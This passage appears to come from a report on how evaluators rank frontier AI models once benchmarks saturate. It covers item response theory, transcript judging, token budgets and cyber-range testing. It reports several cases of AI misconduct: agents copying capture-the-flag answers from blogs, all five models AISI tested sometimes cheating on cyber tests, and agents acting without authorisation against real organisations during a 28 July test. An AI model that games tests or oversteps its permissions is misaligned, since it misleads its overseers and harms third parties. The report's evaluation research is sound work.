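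In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended adaptive testing to items with graded scores instead of pass or fail. On five benchmarks, their method used 2% of the items, and its correlation with the full ranking was 0.12 higher than with random selection. Of the predictions the method marked as confident, 95% were correct.

These savings would be valuable for cyber ranges, where a single attempt can take hours, but an evaluator first needs many models' results on every item to estimate how difficult each one is. Splitting the models at random also makes the check easier than real use at the frontier, because the held-out models are about as capable as the rest, while a new frontier model may be stronger than every model used to estimate the difficulties. In a summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say future models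 will require their own calibration.

An adaptive test can't overcome a ceiling, because it can never be more informative than the whole bank it draws from. Suppose a bank has 500 items with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 2, and the model's ability is 5. The total information, the sum of p(1 − p) over all the items, is about 4.7, so the standard error is about 0.46. Twenty items of difficulty 5 would give slightly more information than the entire bank. The adaptive test would correctly start with the hardest items, but the model would still solve each of them at least 95% of the time.

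### GIM

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) uses item response theory to build and publish a scale for the Grounded Integration Measure, a test of 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one problem, a historian asks where a meeting took place, based on a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. AI judges grade the answers and give partial credit.

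Patel and colleagues at Meta fitted a form of the 2PL model for graded scores to 53 configurations, nearly all of them an AI model at a particular reasoning setting. Their leaderboard covers 47 configurations but only 22 AI models, so the number of independent test-takers is much smaller than 53. A model's ability on one category of problem was usually within a few tenths of a unit of its overall ability. They attribute this to the problems, which tend to require several skills each.

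Of the 820 problems, 615 are public, along with their estimated difficulties and discriminations, and the other 205 are private. Anyone can test a new model on the public problems and place it on the same scale. Using one of the five AI judges gives an ability estimate within about 0.13 units of the five-judge result on average. If a developer trains a model on the public problems, its ability estimate from those should be higher than its estimate from the private ones, so comparing the two provides a check for such training.

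CAISI could publish the difficulties of its own tasks in the same way, without describing any hazardous task.

The scale also helps with missing results. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer 2.3% of the time, which pulled its average score below that of the next setting down. Patel and colleagues treat these failures as missing rather than wrong, which moves the highest setting back above the next one. This is reasonable if server problems caused the failures, as with the interrupted run on Zero Energy. But if long reasoning on hard problems causes them, excluding them makes the model look more capable than it would be in use.

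There is some evidence that better models could still score higher on GIM. Patel and colleagues also gave problems to people who could use AI, and the 15 best had a combined ability of 1.73, above every AI model working alone. But each of the 15 answered only about 15 problems, and the researchers picked them for their high scores, so luck probably accounts for part of the lead. The average participant with AI scored 0.13, near the middle of the leaderboard.

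GIM's error margins would not reveal a ceiling. In the ordinary 2PL model, the standard error grows as a model approaches a perfect score. GIM converts each graded score to log-odds and assumes that the errors are equally large at every level, which gives a different formula:

standard error = s/√(Σa²)

Here s is the typical size of the errors and Σa² is the sum of the squared discriminations of the scored answers. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so Patel and colleagues first reduce it to 0.999, which has log-odds of 6.9. A model with full marks on every problem would therefore get a finite ability. Its interval would be about ±0.05, the same as for a model in the middle of the leaderboard, because the formula doesn't include the model's ability.

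Even in the middle, ±0.05 may be too narrow. The formula counts each judge's score as a separate observation, but the five judges grade the same answers and their scores correlate at 0.92 on average. If the extra judges add almost no independent information, the interval should be about twice as wide. Patel and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps of less than about 0.1 units, and even that margin may be too small for the closest pairs of models.

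## A study of transcripts from tasks that models already solve

Item response theory can't separate two models that solved every item, but each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators who record only pass or fail discard evidence they need. Three of the eleven authors work at AISI. In one of the paper's examples, hacking agents found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs. An agent that does this gets the same score as one that solves the challenge, and only the transcript shows the difference.

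### Different behaviour behind equal scores

Models that solve tasks legitimately can also work in very different ways. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents. The agents in each pair used the same supporting software but different AI models, and their solve rates were within one percentage point of each other. The paper measured six features of the agents' work, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of tests run. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the agents differed significantly on at least three features. Two halves of the same agent's runs differed significantly on at least three features in less than 1% of comparisons.

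Agents can behave differently without differing in capability. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 31 actions per task at low reasoning effort and 54 at extra high. The pairs were also matched only on their overall solve rates, so the two agents in a pair could have solved different tasks.

*DetourBench* (2026) compares models on tasks that they all solve. It gave five models 25 tasks in which they had to find evidence and act on it, and used an exhaustive search to calculate the fewest steps each task required. All five models succeeded on the same eight tasks in all three attempts, but they differed in efficiency on those tasks, measured as the minimum number of steps divided by the number taken. The spread in efficiency between models was three to nine times as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

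Over all 25 tasks, however, ranking the models by efficiency gave a different order from ranking them by success, so the model that wastes the fewest steps on the tasks it solves is not necessarily the one that solves the most. This supports the earlier caution about treating GPT-6.2 Astra's faster and cheaper runs on Zero Energy as a sign of greater ability.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents with statistically indistinguishable scores on CORE-Bench differed in efficiency and reliability. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from a paper's code. The best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. In repeated runs, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32% when asked, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing.

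Such differences matter most to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities if they predict what a model can do on harder tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (Hamada, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether they do. The study came out of the LASR Labs research fellowship, and one of its five authors also works at AISI.

### Simulating saturation with older models

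If every item on a test is too easy, evaluators have no harder items to check their predictions against. Hamada and colleagues therefore simulated saturation using older models and tests that still had some hard items. They grouped models by release date into six-month periods, with up to eight models in each, and used the models from one period to make predictions about those from the next.

The researchers counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the earlier period had all solved it. They used the remaining items to measure each model's ability, with a version of the 2PL model that allows for lucky guesses. Each prediction method had to predict the newer models' abilities from the earlier models' measured abilities and transcripts of successful attempts on up to 100 saturated items. It received no information about the newer models' results on the remaining items.

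The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity items are 39 hacking challenges from CyBench and 78 from InterCode-CTF. Models work through the coding and cybersecurity tasks in many steps using software tools, and they answer the science and mathematics questions without tools.

Hamada and colleagues compared four ways of using the transcripts with a baseline that gives every newer model the average ability of the earlier ones. The baseline represents an evaluator who has only the saturated scores and so cannot tell the newer models apart. The table gives the average squared error over the 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, and its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical error in units of ability.

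| Method | What it uses | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge's choice between two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Transcript features | Length, tool calls and rates of certain words, such as expressions of doubt | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent each transcript's content | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge's score from 1 to 10 for one transcript | 1.01 | 1.0 |
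| Baseline | The average ability of the earlier models | 1.37 | 1.2 |

The baseline's error was 5.3 times that of pairwise judging. Pairwise judging was also the only method significantly better than the baseline on the study's main statistical test, which accounts for each method's uncertainty and penalises confident mistakes. On squared error alone, embeddings and absolute scoring were also significantly better than the baseline, but reduced it by only about a quarter.

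### How pairwise judging works

The judge is an AI model from the earlier period. It reads a task and two correct transcripts from different models, and decides which came from the more capable model. It then sees the same pair in the opposite order, in case it tends to favour the first transcript. Hamada and colleagues compared every newer model with every earlier one on the items that both had solved.

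They converted the results into abilities in much the same way as a rating system for sports teams. If the newer model wins w of n judgements against an earlier model, the log-odds of winning are roughly:

log((w + 1)/(n − w + 1))

Adding one to each side prevents an infinite result when one model wins every time. To convert these log-odds into a difference in ability, Hamada and colleagues also had the judge compare the earlier models with one another. The abilities of those models were already known, so the researchers could estimate k, the amount by which the log-odds rise for each unit of difference in ability. Dividing the newer model's log-odds by k gives its estimated lead over the earlier model.

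Suppose a newer model wins 15 of 20 judgements against an earlier model. Its log-odds are log(16/6), or about 0.98. If k is 0.5, the estimate puts the newer model about two units above the earlier one. The final prediction is a weighted average of such estimates over all the earlier models and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the earlier models' average ability. The method leaves out any benchmark on which the judge's choices don't favour the more capable of the earlier models.

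In one example, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, and GLM-5.2 both answered a physics question correctly. gpt-oss-20b recalled the key fact as a standard result, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's transcript in both presentation orders. When it scored the transcripts separately, it gave each 6 out of 10, so absolute scoring did not distinguish the models on this question.

The judge missed a mistake in GLM-5.2's derivation. Hamada and colleagues point out that the judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer because it included a derivation, whether or not the derivation was correct. A judge that rewards thorough-looking answers could overrate a model that writes more. However, length is unlikely to explain most of the method's success, because the transcript features also included length and predicted ability much less well.

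Other research gives reasons to distrust AI judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first answer on 72% of the questions. Both judges usually picked a winner even when their separate ratings of the two answers were almost equal. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate very small differences in quality.

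Hamada and colleagues found the same gap between choices and scores, but in their study the choices were informative, because they predicted performance on items the judge had not seen. A forced choice can apparently detect differences too small to change a score out of ten. Combining many verdicts also reduces random errors, but not systematic ones, and in mathematics in early 2026 the predictions got worse as the judge saw more items.

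### What a fivefold reduction means for two tied models

The baseline is easy to beat because newer models are usually stronger than older ones. In coding, the models from early 2026 were on average about one unit more capable than those from the previous six months, by the study's overall ability estimates. That difference would account for more than half of the baseline's squared error of 1.64 in that period. A method could therefore do much better than the baseline by rating the new models higher as a group, even if it couldn't tell them apart.

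Telling two new models apart requires more precision. In hacking, the eight models from early 2026 covered a range of about one unit of ability, and pairwise judging had a typical error of about 0.45 units. If the errors for two models were independent, a model half a unit better than another would get the lower estimate about one time in five. The ranking could be more reliable if some errors affect both models equally, because those would cancel out. But Hamada and colleagues did not have the judge compare the newer models with one another, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well it would rank two tied frontier models.

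The measured abilities are also uncertain. The study lists 23 models with hacking results, which is few for a 2PL fit, and most of the 95% intervals for hacking ability extend 0.3 to 0.4 units on either side of the estimate.

A further analysis in the appendices, which allows each method's performance to vary between domains, gives a smaller overall advantage. It estimates that pairwise judging reduced error about 2.4-fold, with a 95% interval from almost no reduction to fivefold. The advantage was clear in coding and hacking but not in science or mathematics.

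The results also depend on how saturation is defined. Hamada and colleagues counted an item as saturated once three strong models had solved it, so weaker models could still fail it. They repeated the analysis using only items that every earlier and newer model had solved, which is closer to a tie between perfect scores. The error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. In hacking it rose from 19% to 40%, and in science pairwise judging no longer beat the baseline.

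Part of this change comes from the ability measure, because every item removed from the saturated set is added to the harder items used to measure ability. But the removed items may also be the ones where strong and weak solutions are easiest to tell apart. Transcripts from tasks that every model solves still contain useful information, at least in coding and hacking, but the fivefold figure probably overstates how much.

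### The parts of a transcript that mattered

To find out where this information was, Hamada and colleagues removed parts of the transcripts and repeated the predictions. For hacking, the prediction error rose when they removed either the models' reasoning or the models' tool use. A hacking transcript without the reasoning still shows which commands the model ran, but not why it chose them.

They also divided each transcript into thirds. In coding, any one third was enough for the judge to beat the baseline. In hacking, only the last third was enough by itself, and removing it made the predictions significantly worse. An evaluator who had a judge read only the start of each hacking attempt to save money would lose much of the benefit.

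Some of what the judge detected applied to more than one domain. Coding transcripts predicted hacking ability with a squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.26 for hacking transcripts and 1.39 for the baseline. Science and mathematics transcripts predicted it no better than the baseline. An evaluator with few hacking tasks could therefore use coding transcripts, but their success suggests that the judge may be responding to general skill at long tasks. It could then miss differences in particular hacking skills, such as those CAISI's tests suggested between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

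### The first reasoning models and other failures

The main results cover only late 2025 and early 2026. Hamada and colleagues also tested science and mathematics in three earlier periods. The next table gives the squared error of pairwise judging, with the baseline's error in brackets.

| Domain | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.11 (1.65) | 0.54 (0.54) | 0.65 (1.16) | 0.17 (0.85) | 0.25 (0.45) |
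| Mathematics | 1.61 (1.61) | 0.11 (0.53) | 3.97 (3.41) | 0.27 (2.23) | 0.57 (0.41) |
| Coding | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.17 (2.65) | 0.11 (1.64) |
| Hacking | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.32 (1.08) | 0.20 (1.70) |

In four of the ten science and mathematics results, pairwise judging was no better than the baseline. In two of these, the errors were equal, probably because the judge's choices were useless and the method fell back on the earlier models' average. Across all ten results, pairwise judging reduced the average error by only about a third.

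The worst result was in mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived. The squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The second figure was so high because the judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On an item with a discrimination of 1, an error of that size understates a model's odds of success by a factor of 8 to 20.

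The judge came from the previous period, before reasoning models were common, so the unfamiliar reasoning text might have misled it. Removing that text lowered the error only to 3.37, so the text explains at most part of the error. Transcript features did much worse in the same period, with a squared error of 578, because their relationship to ability in the older models did not hold for the new ones.

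The method underestimated the new models here, which is a serious weakness for dangerous capability testing. Evaluators most need a warning when a new kind of model is much stronger than its predecessors.

A large jump in ability alone probably did not cause the failure. Pairwise judging's error did not increase measurably as newer models moved further beyond the strongest earlier one, while the other methods' errors did. Pairwise judging seems to work for a model that is better in familiar ways, but not necessarily for one that works differently. It also depends on recent models for comparison. When Hamada and colleagues predicted the science abilities of the early-2026 models using models from 2023, the squared error rose from 0.25 to 10.39.

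### Use by evaluators

Hamada and colleagues suggest that transcripts could keep saturated tests useful for longer when evaluators can't build harder ones quickly enough. But they say the methods they tested are not yet reliable enough for this, because performance varies so much over time.

An evaluator would need earlier models of known ability that had solved some of the same tasks. The strongest of these matter most, since leaving them out did much more damage than leaving out the weakest. On Zero Energy, the only earlier model AISI tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range, so there is no successful earlier attempt to compare with the two Astra models' attempts.

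Many developers of closed models hide their models' reasoning, which was one of the most informative parts of the transcripts. Hamada and colleagues tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They removed the reasoning from every transcript, including those of the open-weight models used for comparison. Pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models, but the study did not repeat the test for hacking, where removing the reasoning had increased the error.

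The error also depends on the choice of judge. Replacing the selected judge with another strong model from the same period typically changed the squared error by 0.30, which is small compared with the method's advantage over the baseline but larger than its average error of 0.26. Averaging the verdicts of three judges usually made little difference.

Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each six-month period, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. In coding and hacking, judging a tenth of the items was enough to beat the baseline and cost about $6. Cyber ranges would be harder to judge because their transcripts are much longer. Hamada and colleagues left out any pair of transcripts too long for the judge to read at once. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used tens of millions of tokens per run on Zero Energy. Much of that was probably text the model read repeatedly, but two such transcripts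 might well be too long to compare in full.

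## Test design and test settings published by government institutes

Transcript methods are not yet reliable enough to tell tied models apart, so evaluators still rely mainly on test design and settings. Government institutes have published experiments and advice on both. Their best evidence concerns the token budget, the cap on tokens per attempt.

### Larger token budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each reported running some of their private hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AI models can't hold that much text at once, so software condensed the earlier parts of each attempt. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were never solved with 10 million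 tokens but were solved at least once with 50 million.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another five points would take a budget of nearly 100 million tokens.

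AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the supporting software.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI then ran a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testing six AI models on five benchmarks outside hacking. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In only half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct. The table shows how much scores rose, on average, between the budget that published evaluations typically use and the study's larger budget.

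| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
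| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems, so each problem counts for eight points. The software gains look small because typical budgets for those benchmarks are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised software performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, even a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

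Hacking is that kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Results on The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, are more mixed. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released up to February 2026 and found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping. In the newer data, Claude Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, completing a high average number of steps but not all 32. A bigger budget would probably do little to separate it from another model that levelled off at the same average.

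### How a cap can hide a difference or reverse a ranking

The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. AISI found this by examining the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a 40-hour task needs roughly 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

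A fixed token cap cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, and near the top of a test those may be the only tasks that can separate two models. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 20 million, all of them would have tied at zero completions.

A token cap can also reverse a ranking if one model gains more from extra tokens. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks with 2 million tokens and gains three percentage points each time the token limit doubles, while model B solves 30% and gains six. Model A would rank first with a cap of 2 million tokens, but model B would rank first with a cap of 32 million, solving 54% of tasks to A's 52%.

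| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 47% | 44% |
| 20 million | 50% | 50% |
| 50 million | 54% | 58% |
| 100 million | 57% | 64% |

An evaluator who tested at a single budget would correctly rank A first at 10 million tokens, report a tie at 20 million, or rank B first at 50 million. In practice, newer models usually lead at small budgets too, so a gap that widens as the budget grows is probably more common than a reversal.

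AISI's time horizons for hacking depend heavily on the token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The frontier's lead over that model grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio between their horizons rose only from about 3 to 3.5. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by a little over a third.

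The 14-hour figure has the same weakness as METR's estimates near the top of its suite. AISI said in May that the longest task in its hacking suite was 12 hours long, so unless it has since added longer tasks, the estimate lies beyond all the data. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that AISI also uses the lower cap, 2.5 million tokens, to keep results comparable. That cap keeps the horizon within the range of the tasks but understates what a model can do with more tokens. Raising it to 50 million gets closer to the model's full capability, but AISI has few tasks hard enough to measure it.

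McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. Large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, which usually matters most for a threshold decision, while small budgets show what an attacker with little money could achieve. For single tasks, a research note from METR (2026) proposes a simpler rule, that the raw score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, and otherwise the measure has to account for spending. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when a model stops reaching new tasks.

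Irregular has proposed another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At very small budgets it is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. For a model that always succeeds, it equals the average cost of an attempt, so it can separate two models with perfect records. The caution about prices and efficiency for the Astra models on Zero Energy applies here too.

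Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and by 9 points when they weren't. This feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether an attack worked, but much less so for a biology question, because a user who needed the model's help couldn't tell it that an answer was wrong.

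### Agent software and the Booz Allen ranking

In a hacking test, agent software passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Some agent software also gives the model tools, memory and feedback. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ranked 18 models with almost no supporting software, then tested how much such software matters.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores each model on how far it gets into a defended company network and on how well it finds flaws in software, then averages the two scores. Claude Mythos came first with 80 and Grok-4.5 second with 49. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 tied at 38, but Muse Spark scored 56 for intrusion and 20 for finding flaws, while Kimi K3 scored 38 for both.

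Booz Allen's test of finding software flaws had one task that was too easy to separate the models and another that was too hard for most of them. American and Chinese models alike scored near the maximum on a flaw that the firm had planted in a small program. Nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, which only Anthropic's strongest models found. Items of intermediate difficulty might have separated the nine.

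Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th with 13 points. Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model an "attack harness", agent software built for hacking, and reports that it "rivaled" Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, writes that the 15th-ranked model matched the leader. This is good evidence that a ranking made with minimal software may not hold once attackers add their own. It is weaker evidence that the two models are equally capable, because Mythos had little room to improve. When it started with a stolen employee credential, Mythos had already gained full control of the network in every attempt without the harness.

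Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells cyber services and announced the report together with a new product for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). This is a reason to be cautious about its claim that most models will be able to complete such an intrusion within six months. It matters less for the models' ranking, because Booz Allen scored them from network logs and other records.

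Booz Allen expanded the ranking to 30 models in its October update. Claude Opus 5 ranked first and gained full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen credential, so a stronger model could only tie with it on that measure. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen lacked the special access their developers require, so their overall scores don't reliably measure their ability at intrusion. AISI avoids this problem on its ranges by testing with the developers' safeguards off.

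The choice of software depends on the purpose of the test. Giving every model the same simple software makes a comparison fairer, although it may still suit some models better than others. Judging whether a model has reached a threshold requires the best software a capable attacker would use, which may differ between models. In 2025, AISI and its counterpart in Singapore led a joint exercise on testing AI agents. They focused on methods rather than scores because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect results.

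### Repeated runs and hierarchical models

A statistical model can help an evaluator use repeated attempts properly. In May 2025, AISI introduced HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations whose results fall into nested groups, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. Models of this kind are called hierarchical. A simple one for pass-or-fail results is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + m + t

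Here p is the chance of success, μ is the overall average, m is the AI model's advantage over that average, and t is how easy the task is. This is the 1PL model in different notation, plus the assumption that the values of t follow a bell curve. The statistician estimates the width of that curve from the results.

The extra assumption helps evaluators avoid a common mistake. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, always solving eight and never solving the other two. An evaluator who treated the 100 attempts as independent would report 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. But the evaluator has sampled only ten tasks, and the repeated attempts at each one all gave the same result. As an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks, the 80% has a standard error of about 13 points. An evaluator who used the 4-point figure would see a ten-point lead over another model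 as significant when it could easily be chance.

Hierarchical models also pull extreme results toward the average, which is sensible when there are few attempts. If an AI model succeeds in both of its attempts at a task, its estimated success rate on that task will be below 100%, closer to its average on similar tasks. But like the 1PL and 2PL models, a hierarchical model can't distinguish between two AI models with identical perfect records.

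### Stopping early with optstop

AISI's optstop is an open-source tool that helps evaluators decide when they have made enough attempts. It uses a hierarchical model to calculate a credible interval, the range that probably contains the AI model's true score. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when this interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise the test runs to its planned length. Unlike adaptive item choice, optstop doesn't need to know the difficulty of the items beforehand, so it is more practical for new tests.

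AISI tested optstop on public benchmarks with three kinds of scoring and three levels of model performance. The tool cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, gives these savings for an evaluation of 200 items with ten attempts each, so optstop used between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 planned attempts. AISI notes that savings would be smaller in an evaluation that planned fewer attempts. A cyber range with ten runs has few that can be cut, although cutting even two or three can save days of computing.

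An evaluator using optstop to rank strong models would need to choose the target width of the uncertainty interval carefully. Scores vary less near the maximum, so the interval narrows faster there. To reach an interval ten points wide, a model that succeeds 97% of the time needs about 60 independent attempts, while one that succeeds half the time needs about 380. Reliably telling a 97% model from a 94% model takes around 750 attempts per model. With a ten-point target, optstop would stop long before that, without separating the two models.

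The tool requests more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success at a dangerous task can be the most important result of the test. When models score near the ceiling, rare failures are the useful results, but AISI's announcement describes no equivalent rule for rare failures. An evaluator who wants to rank models could set the precision target for the difference between two models' scores instead of for each score.

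### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

In February 2026, NIST said that CAISI had recently released a draft of *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for public comment. An evaluator could use the statistical modeling approach in NIST's AI 800-3 report to check whether a benchmark still has items whose difficulty is near the ability of the strongest models.

CAISI also contributed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published a guide for third-party evaluators in July. The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 to seek common ground on automated tests. AISI reported in February that they increasingly agreed on core principles. They also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its software and tools, but had not agreed on how. Booz Allen's experiment shows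 why the choice of method matters for rankings.

The July guide is narrower, covering tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often by using another AI model as the grader, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The guide's advice on repeated trials and sample sizes rests on well-established statistics. It also advises checking for saturation, which shows an evaluator when a test is too easy, but replacing the test still requires writing harder items. At a meeting in Seoul that month, the members also discussed problems they had encountered in testing AI agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

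### Writing harder items

One of AISI's early methods was to ask models hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. In September 2024, it published lessons from several months of this testing, which it described as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. AISI still uses question tests in biology and chemistry.

To test hacking, AISI moved from adapting public capture-the-flag challenges to building its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included defenders watching for an attack. AISI's ranges have realistic network layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools. A range is more informative about a real attack than a short challenge, but takes much longer to make, so an evaluator can build only a few.

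Public hacking tests now stay useful only briefly. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. His company sells AI hacking tests, so he has an interest in making this claim, but AISI's results on its short tasks are consistent with it.

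### Private and classified tests

Keeping test items private, as CAISI does with PortBench, stops developers from training on them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set of short tasks that the company also designed to avoid overlap with public challenges. But when items are private, outsiders can't check whether models tie because they have reached the test's ceiling. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's ISED in the network's series on good practice, recommends sharing enough information for readers to understand and trust the results. An evaluator can do much of this without revealing the tasks, by publishing the number of items, the number of attempts, the token budget and the solve rate for each item.

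High scores can also mislead when models cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five models for cheating on cyber tests and found that all of them sometimes took banned shortcuts.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave US federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking capabilities of frontier models, in which developers take part voluntarily. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps.

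The order uses the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Because the decision depends on a threshold, the tests need items close to that threshold. Nobody outside the process can check whether the tests include such items, because both the tests and the threshold are secret.

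The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance act as independent assessors. Using them would add time and cost, but they could check for ceiling effects and faulty items without making the tests public. Such a check is needed more now that CAISI has stopped publishing evaluations.

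### Cost and security

A single long attempt is affordable, but the cost of repeated attempts adds up. In the March study, an attempt at AISI's hacking tasks with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's attempts cost no more than $20, though a few of the hardest approached $100. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Runs on Zero Energy cost far more, and the range took months to build. Evaluators can therefore usually afford many attempts at short tasks, which the best models already solve, but only a few at the long ones that might separate them.

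Security also limits how evaluators can test. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 attempts at one challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the agents could do with the tools a real attacker would have.

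AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has since tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

The new controls make it harder to compare models tested under them with models tested earlier. A model without full internet access can't look up tools or published techniques, so it may score lower than an equally capable model that had access. It also can't find the answer online, which makes a success easier to interpret. To compare an older model with a newer one fairly, AISI would need to run both under the new conditions.

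### Which practices can break a tie

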